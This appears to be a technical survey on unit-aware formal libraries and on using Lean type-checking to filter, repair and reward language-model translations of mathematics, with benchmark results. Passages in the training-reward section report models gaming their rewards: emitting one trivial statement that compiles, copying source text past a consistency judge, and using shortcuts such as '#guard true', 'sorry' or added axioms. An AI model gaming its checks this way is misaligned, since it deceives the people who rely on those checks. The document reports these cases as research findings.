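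Showing that a statement is dimensionally *incorrect* takes only one well-chosen change of units. Suppose the units of length, time and mass shrink by factors of 2, 3 and 5. The numerical value of a quantity with exponents p, q and r is then multiplied by 2^p · 3^q · 5^r. Because 2, 3 and 5 are different primes, this product is 1 only if all the exponents are 0. For instance, the ratio of v/(2a) to d has exponents −1 for length and 1 for time, so its value is multiplied by 3/2 and it cannot be a pure number. Physlib's examples use this trick. In October 2025, Moreira-Rosa completed a Lean proof that different dimensions give different factors, even when the exponents are fractions.

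### Recording the unit as well as the dimension

The three Lean designs described so far include a quantity's dimension in its type, but not its unit. An older Isabelle library, presented in *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster and Wolff, 2023), gives each quantity a type with three parts: the kind of number, the dimension, and the system of units. Equating 20 metres with 30 pounds is a type error because the dimensions differ and so do the systems of units.

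Isabelle's types, unlike Lean's, cannot contain ordinary data. Foster and Wolff therefore created a small type for each base dimension and further types for products and inverses. They ran into another form of Tao's problem, because length · time⁻¹ · time and length are different type expressions. They solved it by extending Isabelle's checking process with a step that computes the exponents and rewrites the dimension in a standard order wherever the user marks a quantity for conversion.

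The unit-system tag is useful because unit names are ambiguous. Foster and Wolff give the international yard as 0.9144 metres and the old British imperial yard as about 0.9143992. Gallons differ far more, at about 277 cubic inches in the imperial system and 231 in the American one. But the tag does not distinguish units within a system. An hour and a second are both SI times, and the library can prove that one hour equals 3,600 seconds, or that 25 metres per second equals 90 kilometres per hour.

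Moreira-Rosa's Lean library, *lean-units* (2025), can record a quantity's unit in its type. Quantities in light years and metres then have different types, and an author has to request a conversion between them. The library can also separate units that have the same dimension. As Moreira-Rosa explained in the thread of Walck and colleagues, it can stop someone from adding a frequency in hertz to a radioactivity in becquerels, although both are "per second". The same method could keep torques separate from energies. The disadvantage is that authors have to write more conversions. In *Dimensional analysis*, Moreira-Rosa and Murrills (2025) discussed an early version that required an explicit conversion even to add a quantity in hertz to one in 1/second, although the two units mean exactly the same thing.

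Botta and Jansson, who wrote a small library for the language Idris, considered putting units into types and decided against it. They argue that a length is the same whether someone defined it as one metre or as 1.093613 yards, so its type should not show the difference. This argument is convincing for a theorem of physics, but less so for a number that a language model has just copied from a document, because the model may confuse the units when it copies.

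| Library | What the type of a quantity records | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bobbin and colleagues | Dimension | Any number type with suitable arithmetic |
| Tao | Dimension | Integers at first, then fractions |
| Physlib | Dimension, with a proof of correct scaling | Fractions |
| Foster and Wolff | Dimension and system of units | Integers |
| *lean-units* | Dimension or individual unit | Fractions |

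### Fractional exponents and temperature

Most formulas need only whole exponents, but some need fractions. Engineers measure amplifier noise in volts per square root of hertz, and the statcoulomb, an older unit of electric charge, contains centimetres to the power 3/2. Tao's first version could not express these. He found that if he switched to fractions, Lean would no longer be able to check by computation that two dimensions are equal, because by default it does not unfold its definition of fraction arithmetic when it compares types. Eric Wieser, another participant in the discussion, pointed out a command that lifts this restriction, and Tao updated his library the same day.

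Botta and Jansson's Idris library allows only integer exponents in dimensions, so it cannot define a general square-root function. Such a function would have to accept a length, whose root has the exponent 1/2. Idris therefore rejects the correct formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration of gravity, even though l/g has the dimension time² and its root is a time. The library can still express the formula for the square of the period. Botta and Jansson kept integer exponents because they are simpler and because a program can always decide whether two integers are equal, which is not true of arbitrary real numbers.

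Temperature is harder because its everyday units have different zero points. Metres become centimetres by multiplication, but degrees Celsius become kelvins by adding 273.15. Physlib's definition of a dimension covers only multiplication. Tooby-Smith doubted that a definition with offsets would make sense even on paper, and gave the example of the ratio E/(kT), where E is an energy, k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the temperature. This ratio is a pure number that stays the same if T changes from kelvins to another scale that starts at absolute zero, but changes if T is in degrees Celsius. Entering 20 instead of 293.15 for a temperature of 20 °C makes the ratio almost 15 times too large without changing any dimension.

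Foster and Wolff define a Celsius temperature as a conversion to kelvins, which avoids this particular error if the author uses it. But a temperature and a temperature difference still have the same dimension. Suppose an author wants to raise 20 °C by 10 degrees and adds "10 °C" in this notation. The library converts both numbers to kelvins first:

```
293.15 K + 283.15 K = 576.30 K, which is about 303 °C
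```

The sum is dimensionally correct but far too high, close to the melting point of lead. Tyler Josephson, a chemical engineer and one of Bobbin's co-authors, noted in the thread of Walck and colleagues that nearly all physical formulas use either absolute temperatures or temperature differences. The one exception he knew was Antoine's equation, an approximate formula for vapour pressure whose constants depend on the temperature scale. A library can therefore require kelvins almost everywhere, and the remaining risk is mostly that numbers are entered into the formula incorrectly.

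### What the check decides about the braking distance

The table below shows how a dimension check handles the braking calculation and six variations of it. In the last row, the driver needs one second to react before braking.

| Version | Result | Dimension check |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2a) with v = 50 km/h | 12.1 m | Accepted |
| v/(2a), without the square | 0.87 s | Rejected, because the result is a time |
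| v²/(2a) + v | None | Rejected, because it adds a speed to a length |
| v = 50 m/s instead of 50 km/h | 156 m | Accepted |
| v²/a, without the 2 | 24.1 m | Accepted |
| a = −8 m/s² in the same formula | −12.1 m | Accepted |
| Total stopping distance without the distance covered before braking | 12.1 m instead of 25.9 m | Accepted |

As with the activation energy in the reactor models, a library can prevent confusion between km/h and m/s only if the formal text includes the unit from the source.

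The other accepted mistakes would pass in any of these libraries. Tooby-Smith's definition explains why. An equation is dimensionally correct if its validity does not depend on the choice of units. To test the formulas, we can measure everything in centimetres instead of metres:

```
                 metres     centimetres
v                 13.9         1389
a                  8            800
v² / (2a)         12.1         1206       100 times as large, as a length should be
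v² / a            24.1         2411       100 times as large, as a length should be
v / (2a)           0.87           0.87    unchanged, so not a length
```

A dimension check tests whether an equation's truth depends on the choice of units. The equation d = v/(2a) fails because it could be true in metres, for a car that stops after 0.87 m, but false in centimetres. The equation d = v²/a passes even though it is wrong for our car, because it is wrong in every unit.

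We can also calculate how much freedom remains. Suppose the braking distance depends only on v and a, and has the form d = k · v^p · a^q for some number k. The exponents of length and time must match on both sides:

```
length:    p +  q = 1
time:     −p − 2q = 0       so p = 2 and q = −1
```

The requirement determines both exponents, which gives d = k · v²/a without any knowledge of mechanics, but it leaves k open. We need mechanics to find that k is ½.

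Buckingham's Pi theorem, which Botta and Jansson formulate in Idris, extends this reasoning to any number of quantities. If the driver's reaction time t also matters, v, a and t can form a dimensionless ratio, at/v. The theorem then allows every formula of the form

```
d = (v² / a) · Φ(at / v)
```

where Φ is an arbitrary function. The correct choice is Φ(x) = ½ + x, which gives v²/(2a) + vt. Leaving out the reaction distance amounts to choosing Φ(x) = ½. The two are equally acceptable to a dimension check, although the missing term, 13.9 m for a reaction time of one second, is larger than the braking distance itself.

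The number of dimensionless ratios is the number of input quantities minus the number with independent dimensions. In mechanics, at most three quantities can have independent dimensions. A mechanical world model whose output depends on 20 parameters therefore has at least 17 dimensionless ratios, and the dimension check does not constrain how the result depends on them. This suggests that the check constrains a short textbook formula much more tightly than a large simulation model, at least when it is applied only to the final result. Checking every intermediate equation helps because each has fewer inputs.

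Experts can also get pure numbers wrong. The introduction to Foster and Wolff's paper converts 30 pounds to about 9.07 kilograms, which is the value for 20 pounds. The correct value is about 13.6 kilograms. Both sides of the equation are masses, so a dimension check would not catch the error.

### Quantities without a declared dimension

All of this presupposes that somebody has told Lean which quantities have dimensions. The kinetic-energy example of Krippendorf and colleagues declares mass and velocity as plain real numbers, and Lean will add any two real numbers:

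```
p.mass + p.velocity     -- compiles
```

Adding a mass of 2 kilograms to a speed of 3 metres per second gives 5, or 2,003 if the mass is in grams. The sum has no physical meaning, but it contains no type error because the types don't record physical dimensions. Declaring the two fields as `Mass` and `Speed` from a library such as Tao's would make Lean reject the addition.

Krippendorf and colleagues keep their example simple to explain how proofs work, but the same thing happens in larger projects. Tooby-Smith remarked in September 2025 that definitions throughout Physlib used its types for space and time, but hardly any used the corresponding units. A library can have an excellent unit system that most of its formulas don't use, leaving human reviewers to catch dimensional mistakes in those formulas.

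The declared dimensions may also be wrong. The Boltzmann constant converts temperature into energy, and its SI unit is kg·m²/(s²·K). Bobbin and colleagues give this unit correctly in a table, but the Lean definition printed in their paper omits the mass:

```
declared dimension:   length² / (time² · temperature)
value:                1.380649e-23 · metre² / (second² · kelvin)
```

The declared dimension and the value match, so Lean accepts the definition. The mistake would show up as soon as someone multiplied the constant by a temperature and tried to use the product as an energy. Similarly, the code that Moreira-Rosa posted in the thread with Murrills defines the katal as a mole times a second instead of a mole per second.

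Foster and Wolff show two ways to reduce this risk. They define the Boltzmann constant in joules per kelvin, reusing a unit they have already defined instead of counting exponents again. They also test their definitions by proving well-known equations between units, such as one volt equals one watt per ampere. A language model could easily write many such equations, and a wrong exponent in a unit would make some of them unprovable.

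The choice of base dimensions also affects which errors a checker catches. In August 2025, Physlib had five: length, time, mass, charge and temperature. Without a dimension for the amount of substance, an energy and an energy per mole have the same dimension, and a formula that confuses the two can pass. Bobbin and colleagues include the amount of substance and let users add others, such as currency. *lean-units* lets users create a base dimension from any name. Some quantities need their own base dimension. Dominic Steinitz reported to Walck and colleagues that doctors measure the hormone erythropoietin in "international units", which have no fixed conversion to moles. He had to pretend that one existed because his software had no easy way to add a base dimension.

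### Natural units

Physicists often simplify their formulas by choosing units in which the speed of light c equals 1, and then leaving c out. E = mc² becomes E = m. These *natural units* are convenient, but they remove information that a dimension check needs. If c is a pure number, a length and a time have the same dimension, so their two exponents merge into one:

```
             length, time, mass        length, mass (with c = 1)
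v               1, −1,  0                    0,  0
a               1, −2,  0                   −1,  0
v² / (2a)       1,  0,  0                    1,  0
v / (2a)        0,  1,  0                    1,  0
```

Speed is now a pure number, so the check accepts v/(2a) as a length, even though this was the one braking formula from the start of this section that it was certain to reject. Converted back to ordinary units, the formula gives a braking distance of 0.87 light-seconds, or about 260,000 kilometres. The check would also accept a kinetic energy with v⁴ instead of v², because any power of a pure number is a pure number.

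Each additional constant that physicists set to 1 can remove another dimension. Particle physicists usually set both the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ to 1, which leaves one of the three mechanical dimensions. If they also set the gravitational constant to 1, no mechanical dimension remains, and every mechanical formula passes the dimension check.

Thomas Murrills asked how *lean-units* would handle natural units, and Moreira-Rosa answered that he would define one system for them and another for SI. This separation prevents an author from accidentally mixing the two systems, but it can't restore the distinctions lost within a system where speed is a pure number.

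A better method for checking is to keep c in the formula as a quantity with the dimension of a speed, and to choose units in which its *value* is 1, such as seconds and light-seconds. Physlib's design suits this method well. The equation E = mc² is dimensionally correct, so if it holds in one system of units, it holds in all of them. An author can therefore calculate with c = 1 and convert the result to SI. The equation E = m is not dimensionally correct, because it is true only in units where c is 1. Particle physicists give the mass of the electron as 0.511 MeV, although MeV is a unit of energy. In an example in the *lean-units* documentation, the mass is written as 0.511 MeV/c², and the library can convert this to 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms because the c² is included.

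## How much does discarding ill-typed outputs improve formal statements?

In Lean, a formula with mismatched dimensions fails the type check, just as a formula that mentions a nonexistent definition does. If a language model wrote the formula, the simplest response is to throw it away and ask for another. Researchers have mostly measured the benefit of doing this in mathematics, where the text has no units but type errors are common.

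### Sampling, filtering and selecting

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, noticed that the translations Lean rejected were often only slightly wrong. The models mostly used the right vocabulary but made mistakes with Lean's type system or with Mathlib, so another attempt had a fair chance of passing. Their method has three steps:

1. *Sample.* A language model translates the same statement 50 times. The prompt contains 12 worked examples. The temperature, a setting that controls how much the outputs vary, is 0.7.
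2. *Filter.* Lean type-checks every candidate, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a program discards those that produce errors.
3. *Select.* A simple rule picks one of the survivors.

Suppose the source says that if r is a nonzero rational number and x is irrational, then r + x is irrational. A model might write these candidates, shown here without the `sorry`:

```
theorem t (r : ℚ) (x : IrratNum) (hr : r ≠ 0) : Irrational (r + x)
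theorem t (r : ℚ) (x : ℝ) (hr : r ≠ 0) (hx : Irrational x) : Irrational (r + x)
theorem t (r : ℚ) (x : ℝ) (hr : r ≠ 0) (hx : Irrational x) : Irrational (r * x)
```

Lean rejects the first because Mathlib has no type called `IrratNum`. It accepts the other two, even though the last is a theorem about a product. The choice between them therefore depends on the selection rule.

Poiroux and colleagues compared four rules for choosing among the candidates that type-check. The first picks one at random. Majority voting picks the text that occurs most often, and Self-BLEU picks the candidate whose wording overlaps most with all the others. The fourth rule groups candidates that Lean can prove equivalent and picks from the largest group. This last rule needs much more computation and did no better than the simpler ones, so the main results use Self-BLEU. All the rules except random choice work only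 if the model's correct translations resemble each other more than its mistakes do.

### The gain on ProofNet

ProofNet is a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, with 186 in the test set. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, GPT-4o translated 34.9% of the test set correctly with a single output and 53.2% with the new method. Type errors accounted for 86.6% of its original failures. The researchers judged correctness by reading the translations themselves.

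Those scores are now history. A revised version, in which the researchers judged every prediction twice, puts GPT-4o at 31.0% before and 45.1% after, a gain of 14.1 points instead of 18.3. The version published in November 2025 under a new title, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, still gives 45.1% as the best result on undergraduate mathematics. The revised test results for all four models are:

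| Model | Single output type-checks | Single output is correct | At least one of 50 type-checks | Selected output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.0% | 3.3% | 45.7% | 12.0% |
| Llemma 7B | 29.9% | 10.9% | 88.6% | 29.3% |
| Llemma 34B | 29.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 31.0% | 70.1% | 45.1% |

Llemma is a family of open models trained on mathematical text. The smaller model, Llemma 7B, with the type-check filter nearly matched GPT-4o without it. Sampling also takes little compute. Llemma 7B wrote 50 translations of each of the 371 exercises in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

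To see which step produced the gain, Poiroux and colleagues removed the steps one at a time on the other half of ProofNet. GPT-4o scored 26.2% with a single output, 28.4% with Self-BLEU but no filter, 43.2% with the filter and a random choice, and 44.8% with both, so nearly all of its gain came from the type check. The corresponding scores for Llemma 34B were 16.9%, 14.2%, 21.3% and 29.5%. Self-BLEU helped Llemma more than GPT-4o, but only after filtering. Without a filter, it can easily choose an ill-typed output if the model often makes the same error.

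### The arithmetic of filtering

A correct statement must type-check, so filtering never discards a correct one. Suppose 30% of a model's translations are correct and 50% type-check. The chance that a surviving translation is correct is then

```
P(correct | type-checks) = P(correct) / P(type-checks) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60
```

The filter has doubled the accuracy without changing the model. It fails only when no translation survives. If each draw passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n draws survives is

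```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Multiplying the two results gives the chance that the method returns a correct statement when it picks a survivor at random:

| Draws | At least one survives | The method returns a correct statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 59.9% |

Only a better selection rule can raise this above 60%, however many draws are taken. Selection could improve considerably. When Poiroux and colleagues took 1,000 draws per statement from a small open model, at least one draw was correct for 40.5% of the statements, compared with 4.1% for a single draw, but no selection rule they tried came close to reliably picking out a correct draw.

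The formula for n draws greatly overestimates the share of statements with at least one draw that type-checks if p is an average over a whole benchmark. In the experiment with the steps removed, about 33% of GPT-4o's single draws type-checked. The formula then predicts at least one success for 87% of statements after five draws and for practically all of them after 50, but the measured figures were 47% and 66%. The gap arises because p varies greatly between statements, even though the draws for any one statement are independent. In the extreme case, a model that always passes on a third of the statements and never on the rest gains nothing from more draws.

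Many of the statements without a survivor probably had pass rates near zero, since even a statement with a pass rate of 5% has a 92% chance of producing a survivor in 50 draws. The variation in pass rates between statements also makes the survivors less accurate than the first formula suggests. When GPT-4o made a single draw per statement, 77% of the draws that type-checked were correct. The figure fell to 66% for survivors picked at random from 50 draws, because the extra survivors came from harder statements.

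For such statements, the model may lack information. Poiroux and colleagues also built a benchmark of 619 statements from six Lean research projects, many of which use definitions found only in the project's own files. Here they scored translations automatically, by testing whether Lean could prove each one equivalent to a reference translation. This test recognises only about half of correct translations. GPT-4o scored 1.5% when it saw just the statement and 24.6% when it also saw the preceding part of the file, without the proofs. Discarding ill-typed translations then raised the score to 31.6%. Showing the model the available definitions therefore improved the score about three times as much as filtering did.

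### Why better models gain less

If every statement had the same pass rate p, filtering could multiply accuracy by at most 1/p. A model that type-checks half the time can double its accuracy, but one that type-checks 95% of the time can improve by only about a twentieth. The effect is visible on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition problems, where Poiroux and colleagues used the same automatic scoring:

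| Model | Single output type-checks | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 14.6% | 21.3% |
| Llemma 7B | 67.0% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Llemma 7B, fine-tuned for translation | 89.6% | 28.5% | 28.1% |

Discarding ill-typed outputs no longer helps the fine-tuned model. Its training data may have included some of the benchmark, which would inflate its scores, but that doesn't explain why the filter stopped helping.

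*SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) tested a newer specialised translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, on 495 problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. 84.2% of its first attempts type-checked, and an AI judge found 44.6% of the outputs faithful. Under the simple formula, discarding the ill-typed outputs could raise the faithful share to 53% (44.6 / 84.2). The filter can't remove the remaining errors, which are statements that type-check but have the wrong meaning.

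Stricter types could make filtering useful again. Even a model that writes fluent Mathlib may fail often in a library whose types record physical dimensions, and the filter would discard its dimensional mistakes. But it would also discard correct physics that merely lacks a cast or uses the wrong notation for powers. Drafts that treat every quantity as a plain real number pass more easily, so too many of them may remain. Anyone who filters formalized physics this way should therefore first require declared dimensions for the quantities.

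### Checking before the statement is complete

Filtering wastes the effort spent on finishing a translation that already contains an error. *Improving autoformalization via cycle consistency and incremental type-checking using language-model probabilistic programs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes a way to stop earlier. The researchers start from the probability distribution of texts that the language model would write and restrict it to texts that satisfy certain constraints. One is that Lean accepts the types. Another, called *cycle consistency*, is that translating the formal statement back into ordinary language gives something close to the original.

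Slides by Zaiser, Barba da Costa and colleagues, *Automatic (In)formalization of Mathematics via Language-Model Probabilistic Programming and Cycle Consistency*, explain how the program does this. It uses *sequential Monte Carlo*, a standard statistical method, to develop several drafts, called particles, side by side. At each checkpoint it drops the drafts that violate a constraint and replaces them with copies of the surviving drafts. The language model then continues each copy separately, so the copies can diverge.

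The difficult part is checking an unfinished statement. The beginning of a Lean theorem is rarely valid Lean, and ignoring errors at the end of the text does not work because Lean may report an error's location unreliably. Zaiser and colleagues instead wait until the model has completed a parameter, and then add a dummy conclusion. With `True` as the dummy, two drafts of the irrational-number example would look like this:

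```
theorem t (r : ℚ) (x : IrratNum) : True     -- rejected, so this draft stops here
theorem t (r : ℚ) (x : ℝ)        : True     -- accepted, so the model continues
```

A type error in the conclusion itself comes to light only at the end.

With a yes-or-no constraint, this method has the same aim as filtering, which is to restrict the model's own outputs to those that type-check. Its main advantage should therefore be that it needs less computation. The workshop paper does report fewer tokens and a shorter runtime, along with better translations on two benchmarks.

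The preliminary results in the slides show only a small effect on quality. On 50 miniF2F problems, with ten particles each, the average share of correct drafts was 13% without constraints, 14% with the type check, 13.7% with cycle consistency and 16.7% with both. An AI judge that agreed with human labels about 97% of the time scored the drafts. With 50 problems, a one-point difference is half a problem, so this experiment can't show that the type check alone helps. The combination looks more promising, but it also needs a larger test.

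### Repair from error messages

Filtering and incremental checking use only the fact that Lean rejected a draft. In repair, the language model also reads the error message and edits the draft. Repair helps most when the model would make the same mistake in every new draft, such as using a name that Mathlib has since changed. In tests on real-world mathematical definitions, *Autoformalization in the Wild* (Zhang and Valentino, 2025) found that structured refinement improved self-correction by up to 16%, and that supplying relevant definitions reduced errors from undefined names by up to 43%.

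When a model repairs an ill-typed statement, it can remove the error by changing the meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), feedback from Lean helped a translation agent more than any other tool, but nearly half of the resulting gain in compilation came from unfaithful statements. Filtering carries less of this risk because the model writes each draft without seeing the errors in the others. To catch such changes in meaning, some systems add a second check to the repair loop. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives its model tools to check a statement's syntax in Lean and compare its meaning with the original. ATF, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), has several language models compare the meanings and requires them all to agree.

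| Method | When Lean checks | What happens to a rejected draft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | After the whole statement | The program discards it | Wasted drafts, and no help if every draft fails |
| Incremental checking | After each parameter | A copy of a surviving draft replaces it | Many calls to Lean, and late detection of errors in the conclusion |
| Repair | After the whole statement | The model edits it | Edits that change the meaning |

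A sensible way to combine these methods is to filter first and repair only when no draft passes, since this limits edits to the statements that need them.

### Type checking as a training reward

Developers can also use the check while training the model. In 2024, *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* already used Lean's feedback on individual proof steps as a training signal. Many newer systems use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several translations of a statement, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the others in its group:

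```
advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation)
```

If Lean rejects every translation in a group, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that statement. Training on the type check, like filtering, therefore needs at least one translation of a statement to pass.

Su and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first trained some versions on 20,000 pairs of informal and formal statements. In the reinforcement stage, the model wrote eight translations of each of about 16,000 statements. A translation that Lean rejected scored 0. For the rest, Google's Gemini Flash 3 gave a score between 0 and 1 for faithfulness to a reference translation. The tests used the entrance examination problems and PutnamBench, a set of 672 harder problems from an undergraduate competition:

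| Training | Exam: type-checks | Exam: faithful | Putnam: type-checks | Putnam: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Example pairs only | 61.8% | 41.0% | 28.5% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement only | 50.9% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 11.9% |
| Both, on different statements | 77.6% | 51.4% | 47.9% | 23.6% |
| Both, on the same statements | 62.9% | 40.6% | 29.1% | 14.7% |

Reinforcement on new statements added 10.4 points of faithfulness on the examination problems and 9.3 on PutnamBench, while reusing statements from the first stage added almost nothing. The original model was also a poor starting point because, for 60% of the examination problems, none of its eight attempts type-checked. Training on example pairs reduced this to 8%.

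The improvement seems to come mostly from more translations type-checking. Among the examination translations that type-checked, the share judged faithful was 66% both before and after the reinforcement stage. On PutnamBench it went from 50% to 49%. These figures may hide some improvement in faithfulness, because the newly accepted translations probably belong to harder problems. Still, the share of examination problems with at least one faithful translation in eight attempts rose only from 70.9% to 72.7%, so training on these problems mainly taught the model to produce at the first attempt what it could already produce within eight. On PutnamBench that share rose from 34.2% to 43.0%, so training also helped the model translate some new problems faithfully.

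Gemini Flash 3 supplied both the reward and these faithfulness scores, so the model may have learned to score well with this particular judge. *MathForm* (2026) also uses a single judging prompt to select training data, compute part of the reward and evaluate the results. Such gains would be more convincing if an independent judge, or a human check of a sample, confirmed them.

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models without reference translations. A translation earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and a language model judged its meaning consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise. Training on 859 informal statements raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on ProofNet from 4.04% to 26.15%. ProofNet's own statements were among the 859, so a separate test on textbook problems is more informative. Accuracy there rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, compared with 7.5% after conventional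 training on 25,200 example pairs. The judge in these tests accepted about a fifth of the deliberately altered ProofNet statements, so the true accuracies are probably lower.

Filtering still helped after training. When Huang and colleagues drew up to 16 translations from the trained model and kept the first one that type-checked, accuracy on the textbook problems rose from 9.6% to 33.6%, and the share of problems with a translation that type-checked rose from 18.6% to 66.7%. In both cases, about half of the translations that type-checked were judged correct, as the simple formula predicts when the pass rate is still low.

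Huang and colleagues also tried each half of the reward alone. With only the type check, the model quickly learned to answer every problem with the same simple, irrelevant statement, and with only the consistency judge, it copied ordinary language from the problem into its answer. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that rewarded only successful back-translation. The back-translator sometimes repeated the original statement word for word, which earned a perfect score regardless of the Lean text.

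Rewarding compilation alone also works poorly in ordinary programming. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) found that this reward caused the share of programs that compiled to jump early in training and then fall, while the share that also behaved correctly stagnated or declined slightly.

*AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write program specifications in Lean. It awards partial credit in stages, so that a group of imperfect attempts can still receive different scores. Every stage introduces a new shortcut, so the project needed rules to block them. A test such as `#guard true` doesn't count, because it passes without testing anything the model wrote. The rules also cover `sorry` and newly declared axioms, which let an output compile without the checks that later stages rely on. Copying the given test cases into the program earns 0, and altering a test case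 earns 0.1.

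## How often does a statement that type-checks say the wrong thing?

Language models write unfaithful statements that Lean accepts even without training that rewards only compilation, often because they miss an assumption in the source or a convention of the library. In tests on university textbooks, from about 1% to two thirds of the statements that Lean accepted were unfaithful, depending on the system.

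### A test on 227 textbook statements

*Beyond Compilation* tested eight systems on translating 227 statements into Lean. The statements came from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The textbooks contain no Lean, so the researchers had no reference translations to compare with. They accepted an output if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Seven systems answered once, without tools. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could request a draft from a specialised translator, look up definitions and read Lean's error messages.

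| System | Compiled | Accepted | Accepted share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54 of 227 | 45 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 of 227 | 62 | 95% |
| Herald (translator) | 49 of 227 | 23 | 47% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer (translator) | 73 of 217 | 27 | 37% |
| StepFun-Formalizer (translator) | 44 of 217 | 30 | 68% |
| Kimina-Prover (trained on proofs) | 24 of 217 | 10 | 42% |
| Goedel-Prover (trained on proofs) | 47 of 227 | 14 | 30% |
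| GPT-5.2 agent | 198 of 227 | 131 | 66% |

The agent produced almost three times as many accepted statements as GPT-5.2 alone, but a third of what it compiled failed the criterion. Three human reviewers, who did not know the grades, then examined all 67 of these rejected outputs. The majority judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. This gives two estimates of how often a compiled statement from the agent is right:

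```
by the criterion:                     131 / 198        = 66%
with the 13 that reviewers restored:  (131 + 13) / 198 = 73%
```

Both estimates assume that every accepted output is faithful. An expert checked 70 of the accepted outputs and confirmed that 67 were. If that rate holds for all 131, the agent's true figure is about 70%.

These judgements are not exact. On a set of mostly rejected outputs from the agent, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Lean checks later showed that two of the 13 restored statements were wrong. One was false because it had lost the assumption a ≤ b.

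*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports a lower error rate. In a pilot study of 400 outputs from one translation system, about 19% had changed the meaning. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be roughly 15% to 23%. A bigger problem is that the paper describes the system only as state-of-the-art, so it is hard to know which other systems the figure applies to.

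### A matrix inverse that always exists

One of the agent's errors shows how an assumption can disappear without causing a type error. The source says that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses, "i.e., a matrix group", contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation was essentially this:

```
theorem t (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ)) (hne : G.Nonempty)
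    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G
```

It looks like a word-for-word translation. The textbook proof takes any matrix A in G, notes that A⁻¹ is also in G, and multiplies the two to get the identity. But a *singular* matrix has no inverse, and Mathlib still has to give `A⁻¹` a value because its inverse operation accepts every square matrix. It uses the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis:

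```
0 * 0 = 0    is in G        closed under products
0⁻¹   = 0    is in G        closed under inverses, by Mathlib's convention
1            is not in G    the conclusion fails (for n ≥ 1)
```

The formal statement is false, although the textbook theorem is true. In ordinary mathematics, "closed under inverses" implies that the inverses exist, but in Mathlib it doesn't, so the translation needs an extra hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible. The error is easy to miss. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

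Mathlib's type `GL (Fin n) ℝ`, which contains only invertible matrices, would have prevented the error. If G were a set of these matrices, it could not contain the zero matrix, `A⁻¹` would always be a true inverse, and the textbook proof would work.

### Current models make far fewer errors

In October 2026, the same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each with a single attempt and no tools. GPT-6 Astra wrote output that compiled for 94% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96%, both more than the older agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted the output for 83% of all the statements for each model and rejected 54 compiled outputs across the two models.

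Most of these rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed all 54, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its verdicts. They attributed 32 rejections to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, seven to one or both of these, and only four to real translation errors. In one case, the two new models wrote identical text, and GPT-5.2 scored it 10 for one model and 2 for the other.

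A short calculation shows why a judge's rejections become less informative as the systems improve. Suppose a share e of the compiled outputs is unfaithful, the judge wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones, and it wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones. Then

```
share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

Suppose a check rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all outputs are wrong, 79% of the rejected outputs are actually wrong. If only 1% of all outputs are wrong, that share falls to 8%.

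The four confirmed errors amount to about 1% of what the new models compiled. The true rate may be higher because nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, the AI review had missed about one in six of the errors that humans found in earlier outputs, and Opus 5.5 was partly judging its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. A different test also suggests a low rate. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looked for formal problems in which Lean could prove two different answers although the original problem has only one. Of the 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had formalized, 1.8% had this error. This figure is also a minimum because the test can detect only some kinds of error.

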